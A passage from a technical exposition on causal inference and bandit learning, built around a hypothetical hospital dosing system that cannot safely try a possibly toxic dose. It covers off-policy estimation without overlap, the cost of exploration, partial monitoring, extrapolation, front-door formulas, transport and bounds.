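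If the hospital gives dose 4 to only 1 in 500 mild patients, the ten who get it carry a weight of 500 each. The estimate is still right on average, but one more or one fewer recovery among those ten changes it by 0.05. If no mild patient gets the dose, the mild group drops out of the sum and the estimate falls to 0.425. An analyst who trusted that number would conclude that dose 4 is worse than dose 2.

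Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the size of this error is the expected reward from the actions the logging policy never took. Here it is half the patients times 0.95, or 0.475, which is the gap between 0.90 and 0.425. The error remains even with unlimited data because it is a bias rather than a chance fluctuation.

The direction of the error depends on which numbers the analyst assigns to recovery and failure, though that choice should not matter. The formula in effect gives every missing result a score of zero. If a recovery scores 1 and a failure scores 0, a dose that nobody received looks as bad as possible, which seems to confirm the fear that kept people from giving it. If a recovery scores 0 and a failure scores −1, the same dose looks perfect. A system that picked the policy with the highest weighted score would then switch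 everyone to dose 4, even though the data contain no results for it.

Two common fixes don't solve this. One divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. With no mild patients on dose 4, this gives 0.85, which is correct for severe patients but not for everybody. The other caps large weights. According to Porter (2011) in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, this reduces variance but introduces a bias that does not shrink as the sample grows. With ten mild patients on dose 4 and a cap of 50, the estimate averages about 0.47, again below dose 2.

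### Forbidden or merely rare

A group may contain nobody who got dose 4 for two reasons. In a *structural* violation of overlap, something rules the action out. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, whom current guidelines generally exclude from treatment with clot-dissolving drugs. In a *practical* violation, the action was possible, but few or no patients in the sample happened to get it. Zivich and colleagues relate this distinction to that between identification and estimation. A structural violation leaves the quantity unidentified however many patients there are, while a practical one makes it hard to estimate from the available patients.

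The records may look the same whether an option was impossible or merely unlikely. Zivich and colleagues give an example in which all 15 people in one group took the action, so the data don't show what happens without it. In one version, going without was impossible for that group. In the other, each person had a 1 per cent chance of going without, so the chance that all 15 would take the action was 0.99¹⁵, or about 86 per cent. Only knowledge from outside the data can settle which version is true. For dose 4, that could mean asking the pharmacy whether it would have dispensed the drug.

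More records can fill a practical gap, and so can a statistical model that borrows information from similar groups, if its assumptions are right. With a structural gap, researchers have to change the population, change the question, settle for bounds, or rely on a model to extrapolate to cases that cannot occur in the data. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) attributes structural violations to a badly defined target population and warns that no statistical procedure can fix them. That diagnosis fits a drug that some patients are allergic to, because researchers can exclude those patients and still ask a sensible question about everyone else. But it doesn't fit dose 4 at the first hospital, where the system's policy rules out the dose for every patient, so excluding those who could not get it would leave nobody to study.

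Tamano (2025) observes in *DOLCE* that such gaps are common in real systems because logging policies often contain safety rules. The more dangerous people believe an action to be, the less likely the records are to cover it. Records from before a rule was introduced, or from places with a different rule, are therefore worth looking for. Mistakes can also provide data. Zivich and colleagues mention that some patients receive penicillin despite a known allergy, which keeps the probability of that treatment slightly above zero. If one patient in 10,000 gets dose 4 by accident, a hospital with 10,000 patients has a 37 per cent chance of having no such case, and finding a hundred cases would take the records of about a million patients. Staff who give an overdose by accident are also unprepared for it, so the results may differ from those of a deliberate dose 4.

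### The checks that researchers use

A researcher can begin by counting how many patients in each group got the dose, but this becomes impractical as the groups multiply. Hofstede (2026), in *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively*, gives an example from a study of social benefits with seven characteristics, such as income, age and type of home, each divided into a few categories. They make 4,320 combinations, so seeing each one both with and without the benefit takes at least 8,640 people. If the characteristics include an exact age, no sample is large enough. The same problem arises when doctors adjust doses continuously. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) notes that exact values do not repeat, so the answer depends on how the analyst estimates the density of doses around the one in question. The analyst has to judge, for example, whether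 a patient on 3.8 counts as evidence about dose 4.

Researchers therefore usually estimate a propensity score for each patient and look for values near zero or very large weights. According to Hofstede, the most common check is whether the *stabilised* weights average about 1. A stabilised weight is the overall share of patients who got the dose divided by the patient's propensity score. At the second hospital, 6 per cent of patients got dose 4, so the weights are 0.06/0.02 = 3 for mild patients and 0.06/0.10 = 0.6 for severe ones. They average exactly 1 over the 600 patients.

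If no mild patient got dose 4, the average among patients who got that dose would be 0.5, the share of all patients who belong to a covered group. But an analyst who averaged over all 10,000 patients, including those on dose 2, would get 0.975 and might see nothing wrong. For a dangerous action that few people received, the check is useful only if the analyst does it separately for that action.

The *effective sample size* can mislead even more. It estimates how many equally weighted patients would be as informative, and is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 600 patients on dose 4 it is 333. When only ten mild patients get the dose, it drops to 39, which is appropriately low. When none do, it rises to 500, because the remaining patients all have the same weight. Hofstede criticises the usual formula for other reasons and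 proposes a version designed for causal questions, but finds that it too fails when there is no overlap between treated and untreated patients. One form of it then equals the full sample size. Porter describes the same pattern for the variance of the estimate, which can fall as the number of treated patients in a group goes from a few to none, even though the bias grows rapidly.

Porter's thesis recommends the *parametric bootstrap*, a check that can detect this. The analyst fits models to the real data and uses them to generate many artificial data sets. Because the models define the true effect in these data sets, the analyst knows what it is. The analyst then applies the intended estimation method to each artificial data set. If the results are far from the known effect, the real estimate is probably unreliable too. The check is optimistic because it assumes that the fitted models are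 right.

Other methods show where the gap is. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) proposes a method for continuous treatments that shows, for each patient, how well the data support an estimate under the intended treatment. Hofstede also describes regression trees that search for groups in which almost everyone or almost no one got the treatment, and a geometric test of whether a patient's characteristics fall outside the range found among treated patients.

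Many studies skip these checks. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a 2023 review, found that 54 of 79 studies did not mention positivity and only 20 reported a check for violations. Studies that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a treatment policy from rewards, were generally less likely to mention their causal assumptions.

### What it costs to create overlap

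If no hospital has given dose 4, the system could create the missing records by giving it to patients at random. Suppose it gives dose 4 to 1 per cent of 10,000 patients, or 100 people, and its belief that the recovery rate is 0.10 is right. About 58 fewer of them recover than would have on dose 2. The standard error of the estimated recovery rate, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is the square root of 0.10 × 0.90/100, or 0.03. In World B the standard error is the same, but 22 more patients recover than would have on dose 2.

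Choosing the dose doesn't require a standard error as small as 0.03. With 25 patients instead of 100, the standard error doubles to 0.06, but the expected loss in World A falls to between 14 and 15 recoveries. An estimate near 0.10 would still be more than nine standard errors below 0.68. The harm grows in proportion to the number of patients, while the standard error shrinks only with its square root, so the first few patients provide most of the useful information.

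Still more recoveries would be lost if doctors wanted separate answers for different groups. Giving dose 4 to a hundred mild and a hundred severe patients would lose about 116 recoveries in World A. Khan and colleagues note that a logging policy which chooses uniformly among all actions would provide overlap for every possible target policy, but can be ethically or financially prohibitive when the stakes are high. Dividing 10,000 patients equally among the four doses would put 2,500 of them on dose 4, which in World A would lose 1,450 recoveries at that dose alone. The system can't run even the smallest of these experiments unless someone with the authority to permit the dose does so.

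### Overlap and exploration compared

The exploration requirement of learning theory and the overlap condition of causal inference both rule out learning about an action that never occurs. But the two requirements differ, and records that satisfy one may be useless for the other. The last column of the table shows which claims appear in the named works and which follow only from comparing those works.

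| Point of comparison | Overlap | Exploration requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | Anyone's, if someone recorded them | The learner's own, in the future | Inference from the definitions |
| Which actions | Those the target policy might take | Any behaviour a program could specify, for strong asymptotic optimality | Sachdeva and colleagues; Cohen and colleagues |
| How often | At least a fixed probability ε in each group | The probability may shrink towards zero | Zivich and colleagues for overlap; inference from the 1/n rule for exploration |
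| For how long | One sufficient set of records | Forever, for asymptotic optimality | Inference for overlap; Cohen and colleagues for exploration |
| Unmeasured confounding | May remain | Absent if the choice is random | Hofstede for randomised experiments; inference for exploring agents |
| Acting by chance or by choice | A difference in results violates consistency, not overlap | Random trials may mislead about deliberate use | Garrabrant and *Predictable Exploration* for the problem; inference for its classification |
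| Who bears the harm | Patients already treated | Patients still to come | Inference |

Overlap in one set of records can be enough because the task is only to estimate a fixed quantity. If dose 4 works the same way next year, this year's records will still describe it. An asymptotically optimal agent can't assume such stability, because its guarantee also covers environments in which the twenty-first overdose changes everything. A hospital that uses old records is therefore assuming that the drug, the illness and the care around it have not changed in any way that matters.

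Random exploration avoids the confounding that can affect records left by other people. If a coin decides who gets dose 4, about as many mild as severe patients get it, along with a proportionate share of those close to death, whether or not anyone recorded their condition. At the second hospital, doctors chose the patients. Random exploration loses this advantage if staff can overrule the coin. If a nurse quietly spares the frailest patients, the confounding returns, even though the log still shows a random policy.

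Randomisation does not guarantee consistency, though. If dose 4 is safe only when a nurse is expecting it, as in the earlier example, then "dose 4" covers two treatments, and random trials test only the one the nurse is not expecting. An analyst can restore consistency by recording whether the nurse expected the dose and treating the two versions as separate actions. But if the nurse did not expect the dose in any trial so far, the data lack overlap for the expected version, because nobody has tried it.

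### Asking a question that the data can answer

When the data do not cover an action, researchers often study a different one instead. *Effects of projected increases in heat exposure on linguistic development*, a study of two-year-olds, estimated the effects of moderate rises in temperature. It left out the extreme rises projected under high-emissions scenarios because they lay too far beyond the observed temperatures. This was statistically sound, but it means the study gives no estimate for the hottest scenarios.

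Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, developed a general method of this kind. Instead of asking what would happen if everyone got a treatment, he asks what would happen if everyone's odds of getting it were δ times as high. A patient whose probability was π would then get the treatment with probability

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π).

With δ = 1.5, a probability of 25 per cent becomes 33 per cent, and 5 per cent becomes 7.3 per cent. Probabilities of zero and one do not change, so the method does not need overlap, though it still needs consistency and no unmeasured confounding.

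At the second hospital in the table, doubling the odds of dose 4 would raise its probability from 2 to 3.9 per cent for mild patients and from 10 to 18.2 per cent for severe ones. In World B, overall recovery would rise from 0.696 to 0.709. In World A, where recovery at dose 4 is 0.15 for mild patients and 0.05 for severe ones, it would fall from 0.648 to 0.621. The estimate would therefore show whether to use dose 4 more or less often, without anyone having to consider giving it to every patient. But Kennedy calls such effects more descriptive than prescriptive, because they show how results vary with the intensity of treatment but are less useful for recommending the best treatment.

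Zhao and colleagues use the idea to choose policies. They let δ differ from patient to patient and search for the values that give the best expected outcome, if necessary within limits on cost or fairness. The learned policy never gives a treatment to patients who had no chance of getting it in the data, so the estimates remain valid where overlap fails. Zhao and colleagues therefore call this *positivity-free* policy learning.

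Sachdeva and colleagues compare three responses to missing support: forbidding the unsupported actions, filling in their rewards by extrapolation, and allowing only policies that rarely take them. They found the third particularly effective. At the first hospital, the policy that gives dose 4 to one patient in ten would score 0.1 on the measure they limit, so a ceiling of 0.05 would exclude it. They also point out that forbidding unsupported actions rules out the best action if it has no support, even when there are plenty of results for similar actions in similar situations.

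That drawback matters most for a system with a false belief about a dangerous action. At the first hospital the probability of dose 4 is zero, and multiplying its odds by any δ leaves it at zero. The method can therefore consider only policies that use doses 0, 1 and 2, and the system already follows the best of them. Following that policy is a safe way to treat patients in the meantime, but it produces no evidence about dose 4, so the estimate of 0.10 does not change.

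## Inferring the effect from safer actions and other evidence

People can sometimes work out an action's effect without anyone taking it. An engineer who takes a valve apart can learn that it would burst under pressure, because she already knows which faults make valves burst. A learner can infer the effect of dose 4 in the same way if it can observe something that depends on the same unknown facts as recovery at that dose, and knows how the two are related.

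### Learning from signals instead of losses

Learning theorists call the general problem *partial monitoring*. In each round, the learner takes an action while the world is in a state that the learner can't see. The action and the state determine a loss and a signal, and the learner sees only the signal. Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012), in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*, describe the problem with a table of losses and a table of signals, both of which the learner knows from the start.

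Suppose a plant gets a new valve every day, and each valve is either sound or faulty. The operator can run the plant, stop it for the day, or use the day to inspect the valve.

| Action | Cost if sound | Cost if faulty | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 1 | Whether the valve held |
| Stop | 0.30 | 0.30 | None |
| Inspect | 0.35 | 0.35 | Whether the valve is sound |

The *signal matrix* of an action has a row for each signal the action can produce and a column for each state. An entry is 1 if the action produces that signal in that state and 0 otherwise. The matrix for inspecting has the rows (1, 0) for seeing a sound valve and (0, 1) for seeing a faulty one. The matrix for stopping has only the row (1, 1), because the operator sees the same thing in both states. Multiplying the matrix by the probabilities of the states gives the probabilities of the signals.

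To choose between running and stopping, the operator needs the difference between their costs, which is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 for a sound valve and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for a faulty one. A problem has *global observability* if, for every pair of actions, this difference is a weighted sum of rows from the signal matrices. Here

(−0.3, 0.7) = −0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 1),

so the operator can score each inspection −0.3 for a sound valve and 0.7 for a faulty one, and take the average. If one valve in ten is faulty, the average is −0.20 and running is cheaper. If four in ten are faulty, it is 0.10 and stopping is cheaper. Days spent stopping can never settle the question, because every multiple of (1, 1) has two equal entries.

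The definition uses the signals of every action, including running. If running is dangerous, we can apply the definition using only the signals of permitted actions, here stopping and inspecting, and the operator can still compute the difference. Standard algorithms don't follow this restriction. The one that Bartók and colleagues propose starts by taking every action once, which here would mean running the plant on an unchecked valve.

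In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) completed the proof that every finite problem of this kind belongs to one of four classes. The classes differ in how fast the worst-case regret of the best possible learner grows with the number of rounds n.

| Class | Regret grows like | Version of the valve problem |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | A faulty valve costs only 0.2, so running is always best |
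| Easy | √n | Running shows at once whether the valve held |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | Only inspecting shows the valve's state |
| Hopeless | n | No action shows the valve's state |

Easy problems have *local observability*, which means that where two actions tie for best, the signals from the actions that are best at that tie are enough to compare them. Running and stopping tie when 30 per cent of valves are faulty. Inspecting is never best, since its loss is 0.05 higher than that of stopping, so a learner that is not allowed to learn by running must take on extra loss to get information. If it inspects m valves, its estimate of the fault rate is off by about 1/√m, which can add about n/√m to its loss over the other rounds. The losses from inspecting and from the error in the estimate balance when m is about n^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, refusing to learn by running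 raises the regret from 1,000 to 10,000, but the problem remains solvable.

If the loss from a burst were 100 instead of 1, running would be worthwhile only at a fault rate below 0.3 per cent. The operator would need about 1,000 fault-free inspections to be 95 per cent confident of that.

A learner may not need to see the results of its own actions. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, describe a police officer who stands in a different place each day. Criminals who see him run away unnoticed, so from the evening crime report he learns about every place except the one where he stood. Alon and colleagues prove that regret still grows at the same rate, up to constant factors, as it would if the officer saw everything. But if no action the learner can take reveals the loss of some action, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

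These guarantees all assume that the learner knows the loss table. Inspections show the operator how common faults are, but not what a faulty valve does under pressure. Similarly, suppose doctors knew that dose 4 cures 90 per cent of patients who have a certain enzyme and 10 per cent of those who lack it. A blood test would then work like an inspection. In World A nobody has the enzyme, and in World B everybody does. If 80 per cent of patients turned out to have it, the recovery rate at dose 4 would be 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74. However, someone would first have to establish those two cure rates without giving the dose.

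The inspection has to be reliable too. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that answers questions with a cheap language model and can pay to consult an expensive one. Serving the cheap model's answer never reveals whether it was right. Consulting the expensive model does, but only because the paper assumes that the expensive model is correct. If the operator knows that inspections miss a fifth of all faults, they can correct the reported fault rate by dividing it by 0.8. If the operator doesn't know what fraction of faults the inspections miss, the inspections no longer determine the difference.

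*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes *transductive bandits*, a setting close to that of dangerous actions. The learner has to choose well among one set of actions but gets information only from a separate set of exploration actions. The paper also shows that assumptions can replace signals, using an example in which neither of two actions gives any useful signal. The learner has no regret if it can assume that the first action is always better. If it must also allow for a case in which the second is better, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds in at least one of the cases.

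### What one action's reward reveals about another

The dosing system has no inspection and observes only recoveries at the doses it gives, so it must rely on assumptions about how the doses are related. Slivkins and colleagues, who introduced the decoys described earlier, worked out when such assumptions are enough for a greedy learner. They call an inferior action *self-identifiable* if its exact average reward, combined with the assumptions, shows that it is not the best. In World B, doses 0, 1 and 2 are self-identifiable under the earlier assumption that one of the four doses cures at least 80 per cent of patients. In general, all inferior actions are self-identifiable exactly when there is no decoy.

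They prove that if all inferior actions are self-identifiable, the greedy learner's expected regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever data it starts with. After enough trials of an inferior action, the learner knows the action's average well enough to rule it out. They also prove the result described earlier, that a greedy learner can get stuck where a decoy exists. This happens when the first trials of the other actions turn out roughly as the decoy predicts, and the observed average for the action that is best under the decoy then stays close to its true value. Because the learner may never recover, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

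The failure half assumes a trial of dose 4, which the dosing system must not make. Without that trial, a system that starts out favouring World A will certainly stay at dose 2. The success half doesn't require the trial, because a greedy system that assumed some dose cured 80 per cent of patients would rule out the other doses, infer that dose 4 was best and give it. If no dose cured 80 per cent, as in World A, the system would make the same inference and poison patients.

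Few assumptions are this helpful. Slivkins and colleagues show that decoys exist for almost all problems in which rewards are a linear function of an action's features. Suppose each action sets each of two switches up (+1) or down (−1), and the average reward is w₁ times the first setting plus w₂ times the second. The true weights are 0.75 and 0.50, so setting both switches up gives the highest average reward, 1.25. A learner that always keeps the first switch up and the second down gets an average of 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. But weights of 0.125 and −0.125 would give the same average and make this action the best of the four. The learner can't tell the two pairs apart, because this action's average reward depends only on w₁ − w₂.

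They prove the same for almost all problems with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast rewards can change from one action to another. In the decoy, the reward is highest at the learner's current action and falls in every direction as fast as the limit allows. If no assumption links the actions, more starting data doesn't remove the problem. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports earlier proofs that greedy learners can fail with substantial probability even after many initial trials of every action.

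Differences between cases can help the learner predict the effect of an action it hasn't tried. Suppose that in some cases the second switch, when down, counts as −0.9 instead of −1. The same action then yields an average reward of 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. Only the weights 0.75 and 0.50 fit both 0.25 and 0.30, so the learner knows that setting both switches up would yield 1.25, although it has never done so. Slivkins and colleagues prove that no decoys remain in linear problems if the features of each action vary independently of the others' and in every direction. Slight variation is enough in principle, but it makes the prediction sensitive to errors. In this example, an error of 0.01 in one of the two averages shifts the prediction by about 0.20.

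Variation among patients does not help if the dangerous action has a feature that no other action shares. In one of the linear problems for which Slivkins and colleagues find decoys, one weight affects the reward of only one action. Toxicity that begins above dose 2 is like that weight, because its severity does not affect results at doses 0, 1 and 2. Variation doesn't generally help under a Lipschitz condition either, since rewards in one case don't exactly determine rewards in another.

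### Extrapolating with a formula

The records cover three safe doses, so the system can fit a curve to them and predict recovery at dose 4. The table compares three formulas for recovery at dose d.

| Formula | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: 0.503 + 0.09d | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Quadratic: 0.50 + 0.11d − 0.01d² | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Toxic threshold: the quadratic, minus 0.34 for each unit above dose 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

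The straight line differs from the records by less than 0.01. The quadratic matches them exactly, but this isn't evidence for it, because a quadratic can be fitted to any three points. The threshold formula matches them just as well, since its extra term is zero up to dose 2.

The line and the quadratic both predict much higher recovery at dose 4 than at dose 2, but their agreement gives little reassurance because both assume that nothing new happens between the two doses. The doctors don't know whether that is true, and the formulas use the assumption in place of the missing patients' outcomes. If recovery followed a quadratic, the doctors could calculate from the records that it is 0.78 at dose 4, and Worlds A and B would both be impossible.

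Predictions get less reliable further from the data. At dose 6, the line predicts a recovery rate of 104 per cent. The quadratic peaks at dose 5.5, so a system that trusted it and could choose any dose would choose one above 4.

A researcher can test a formula by fitting it to some of the data and predicting the rest. A straight line through doses 0 and 1 predicts 0.70 at dose 2, close to the recorded 0.68. This supports using the line between doses 0 and 2, but the result would be the same if the drug had a toxic threshold at dose 3. Evidence against a threshold has to come from other sources, such as the drug's chemistry.

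Researchers also extrapolate when a strict rule determines who gets a treatment. Suppose a hospital gives dose 4 to every patient with a severity score above 70 and to nobody below it. No score then has patients both with and without the dose, so overlap fails completely. In a *regression discontinuity design*, researchers compare patients just above and just below the cut-off, assuming they are otherwise alike. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* proves that, under mild assumptions about the distributions, even the average effect over all patients can be identified in this design, though some patients must still have taken dose 4.

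### Measured intermediates

A *causal diagram* has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A set of rules called *do-calculus* uses such a diagram to turn questions about what would happen if someone set an action into formulas that can be computed from recorded data. Some of these formulas work despite unmeasured confounding, but they may still require overlap.

Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, worked out which data such formulas require. One of them, the front-door formula, uses a measured intermediate. Suppose the dose x affects recovery y only by changing the concentration z of the drug in the blood. Then

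P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′),

where do(x) means that someone sets the dose to x. The formula combines how often dose x leads to each concentration with how often patients recover at that concentration, averaged over all the doses x′ in the records. It stays valid even if doctors gave larger doses to sicker patients without recording how sick they were, provided that sickness did not also affect the concentration by some other path.

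But P(z | x) is undefined if nobody got dose x, so the records must include patients on dose 4. Hwang and colleagues also require that the concentrations produced by dose x also occur at every other dose in the records. In their example where this condition fails, two models produce identical data but give different values, 0.1 and 0.4, for a probability that the formula needs.

Researchers may not need to give patients dose 4 if they can predict its concentration in another way, for instance from how concentration rises over smaller doses. Suppose they find that dose 4 would give everyone a high concentration, and that 5 per cent of patients on dose 2 reach the same level because their bodies clear the drug slowly. Of a thousand patients on dose 2, 680 recover in either world. But among the 50 who clear the drug slowly, about 45 recover in World B and only 5 in World A. Researchers could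 therefore distinguish the two worlds by measuring concentrations, but not from the overall recovery rate alone.

This method still requires overlap, but in concentration instead of dose, so some patients on dose 2 must have reached the high level. Patients who clear the drug slowly must also be like the others in every unrecorded respect that affects the outcome. If their kidneys are failing, for example, they may die of that and not of the drug. The results from dose 2 also would not show any harm from dose 4 that does not depend on the concentration in the blood, such as damage to the stomach lining.

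Sometimes a diagram permits several formulas, but the records support only one. Hwang and colleagues give cases where the front-door formula works but ordinary adjustment for recorded characteristics doesn't, and cases where the reverse is true. A researcher who finds a gap in the data should therefore look for another formula before giving up. Continuous doses add a difficulty because, according to *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026), a formula can be right for almost every value of a variable and still not determine the effect at one particular value.

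### Experiments on a substitute

Researchers who are not allowed to randomise the dose may be able to randomise something else. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for deciding whether a causal diagram and a set of available experiments together determine the effect of an action that none of the experiments tested.

In the dosing example, doctors could raise the concentration without raising the dose by giving patients on dose 2 a second drug that slows clearance. But if a high concentration is what kills, this experiment is as dangerous as dose 4. A useful substitute has to provide the information without causing the harm. For example, researchers could expose isolated heart tissue to the high concentration, but they would have to assume that patients' hearts respond the same way.

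An experiment creates overlap for the variable it randomises, but only at the levels it includes. The rest of the calculation may still fail for lack of overlap. Kivva and colleagues give an example that we can read as two drugs that patients always take together or not at all, with one outcome for each drug. According to methods based on do-calculus, the data determine what would happen if patients took only the second drug. But Kivva and colleagues construct two models that produce the same data but give different probabilities that the two outcomes would match if patients took only the second drug, 4/9 in one model and 5/9 in the other.

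The algorithm therefore guarantees correct answers only if every combination of recorded values has some chance of occurring, and an action that nobody takes violates that condition. The condition is sufficient but stricter than some problems require. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) lists finding the necessary conditions as an open problem. The general guarantee does not apply to dose 4, so researchers have to check each step of their formula against the data.

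### Other populations and other people's accidents

Another population may include people who took the action. Applying their results to a new population is called *transport*. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) show in *Transportability without positivity* that, in addition to the usual overlap in treatment, transport requires every relevant kind of person in the new population to also occur in the studied population.

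At the second hospital in World B, 95 per cent of mild patients and 85 per cent of severe ones recovered on dose 4. If 80 per cent of patients at a third hospital have the severe form, the estimated recovery rate there on the same dose is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.87. This assumes that patients with the same severity respond the same way at both hospitals. Different nursing or a different mix of other illnesses could make that false.

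The accidental overdoses mentioned earlier may be closer to random than the doses a doctor chooses, because a pharmacist's mistake usually depends less on how ill the patient is. However, people notice and report accidents mainly when they do harm.

Suppose a thousand patients in World B get dose 4 by mistake. Of these, 900 recover and 100 don't. If a poisoning registry receives reports of every failure but only 5 per cent of the recoveries, it will contain 45 recoveries among 145 cases, or 31 per cent, which makes dose 4 look much worse than dose 2. Researchers can correct this by counting each reported recovery 20 times, but only if they know the reporting rates. Every accident must also have some chance of being reported, whatever its outcome, because if recoveries were never reported, the registry would contain only failures in both worlds.

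Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for mistakes rather than harm. They could use a pharmacy audit to find everyone who received the wrong dose, including those who never noticed, and follow them all up. Even then, a patient who swallowed ten times the intended amount, or who got an antidote within the hour, provides little evidence about dose 4 as a planned treatment.

### Joining a mechanistic model to the data

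When a kind of patient is missing from the data, researchers often narrow the question to exclude those patients, or assume that they respond like the others. Zivich and colleagues propose using a statistical model where the data are adequate and a mechanistic or simulation model, based on outside knowledge, where they aren't. This knowledge might come from drugs that act similarly, studies of how the body processes the drug, animal experiments or a panel of experts.

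Suppose the second hospital had given dose 4 only to mild patients. Its data would then give the recovery rate for mild patients, who would contribute 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 to the third hospital's overall rate, but the rate for severe patients would have to come from a model. If pharmacologists put that rate between 0.60 and 0.90, the overall rate would be between 0.67 and 0.91. The overall rate on dose 2 would be 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.56, or about 0.61, so dose 4 would be better across the whole range. Dose 4 would lose its advantage if fewer than about 52 per cent of severe patients recovered on it, so the conclusion depends on how sure the pharmacologists are of their lower figure.

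Zivich and colleagues tested their method on a trial of text messages that offered people either home test kits for sexually transmitted infections or a walk-in appointment. They removed all the women from the trial data and tried to estimate the effect at a simulated clinic where 57 per cent of patients were women. Among the men, 53 per cent of those offered kits got tested, compared with 21 per cent of those offered an appointment. The researchers had to take the difference between women and men from a model. They drew the model's unknown parameters thousands of times from a range of plausible values, so that the final estimate reflected the uncertainty about them.

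With a well-chosen model, the method answered the original question accurately, while leaving out the women or ignoring gender did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the version with accurate outside information, the researchers took that information from the women they had removed, a source real users wouldn't have. In another version, the researchers assumed no particular difference between women and men but allowed for a wide range of differences. A shift of 1 in either direction on the model's log-odds scale, well within that range, would change a testing rate of 53 per cent to 29 or 75 per cent.

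They argue that the simpler approaches are no safer. Applying the men's results to women assumes that the difference is exactly zero, which is a stronger assumption than a range around zero. But the method also makes a strong assumption. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) requires the set of models to be rich enough to include the truth about the region without data. For dose 4, that means including models with a toxic threshold.

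No patient of any kind at the first hospital has received dose 4, so the estimate of its effect would have to come entirely from the mechanistic model. *Accounting for Missing Data in Public Health Research* (2025) advises that without accurate outside information, researchers can still use such a model for a sensitivity analysis, varying the assumptions about the region without data to see how much the result changes.

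## Computing bounds when the effect is not identified

Researchers can often calculate the lowest and highest recovery rates at dose 4 that the data and a stated assumption allow, instead of trying out one assumed value after another. This is called *partial identification*, and these two rates are the *bounds*. Bounds can show that a belief about the recovery rate at dose 4 is wrong, even though they don't show what the rate is.

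The same approach works for a policy. Suppose a target policy picks a fifth of the patients at random for dose 4 and gives the others dose 2. If r is the recovery rate at dose 4, the policy's value is

0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × r = 0.544 + 0.2r.

As before, the records identify only the first term. Khan and colleagues estimate it by a method such as inverse probability weighting, find the smallest and largest values the second term can take under the assumptions, and add each to the first. The range for this policy is a fifth as wide as the range for dose 4, because only a fifth of the patients get that dose.

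### Bounds from the range of the outcome

The weakest assumption is that a recovery rate lies between 0 and 1. Setting r to 0 and then to 1 puts the policy's value between 0.544 and 0.744. These are called *Manski bounds*, although *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) credits both Manski and Robins, who derived such bounds independently around 1990. Even the lower bound exceeds the 50 per cent recovery rate at dose 0, but the average doesn't show what happens to the fifth of patients on dose 4. The bounds for dose 4 are 0 and 1, so they don't rule out any belief about its recovery rate.

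Manski bounds are more useful when some kinds of patients have received the dose. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients at the second hospital had the severe form, and that doctors could give dose 4 only to them. In World B, 85 per cent of severe patients recover on it. They add 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 to the overall recovery rate at dose 4, and mild patients add between 0 and 0.20, so the overall rate is between 0.68 and 0.88. The overall rate on dose 2 would be about 0.61, so dose 4 is better on average even if no mild patient recovers on it. With equal numbers of mild and severe patients, the range would be 0.425 to 0.925. Dose 2's rate would then be 0.68, which is inside that range, so we could not tell from the bounds which dose is better.

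The width of such a range is the share of patients in groups that never got the dose. Susmann and colleagues also let the analyst treat a group that rarely got the dose as if it never had. Ignoring that group's results removes the noise from its large weights but widens the range by the group's share of all patients. This is worthwhile for a group that makes up 2 per cent of patients but not for one that makes up half. The analyst can try many cut-offs for "rarely" and report the narrowest interval, because the method corrects for trying several. In Susmann and colleagues' simulations with poor overlap, these intervals were shorter than ordinary confidence intervals and contained the true effect more often.

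### Bounds from the shape of the response

Nobody at the first hospital has received dose 4, so narrowing the bounds there requires assumptions about how recovery changes with the dose. Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, considers every response curve that fits the assumption and the one outcome recorded for each person, then combines the results across the population. The dosing example is simpler because the average recovery at three doses is known.

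The response is *monotone* if recovery never falls as the dose rises. Recovery at dose 4 is then at least 0.68.

The dose-response curve is *concave* if each extra unit of the drug adds no more than the one before. Going from dose 0 to dose 1 added 0.10, and going from dose 1 to dose 2 added 0.08. Two more units can therefore add at most 0.16, so recovery at dose 4 is at most 0.84. Concavity sets no lower limit, because a concave curve can turn down arbitrarily steeply. The assumption may also be false, because some drugs do little until the dose reaches a certain level and then start to work quickly.

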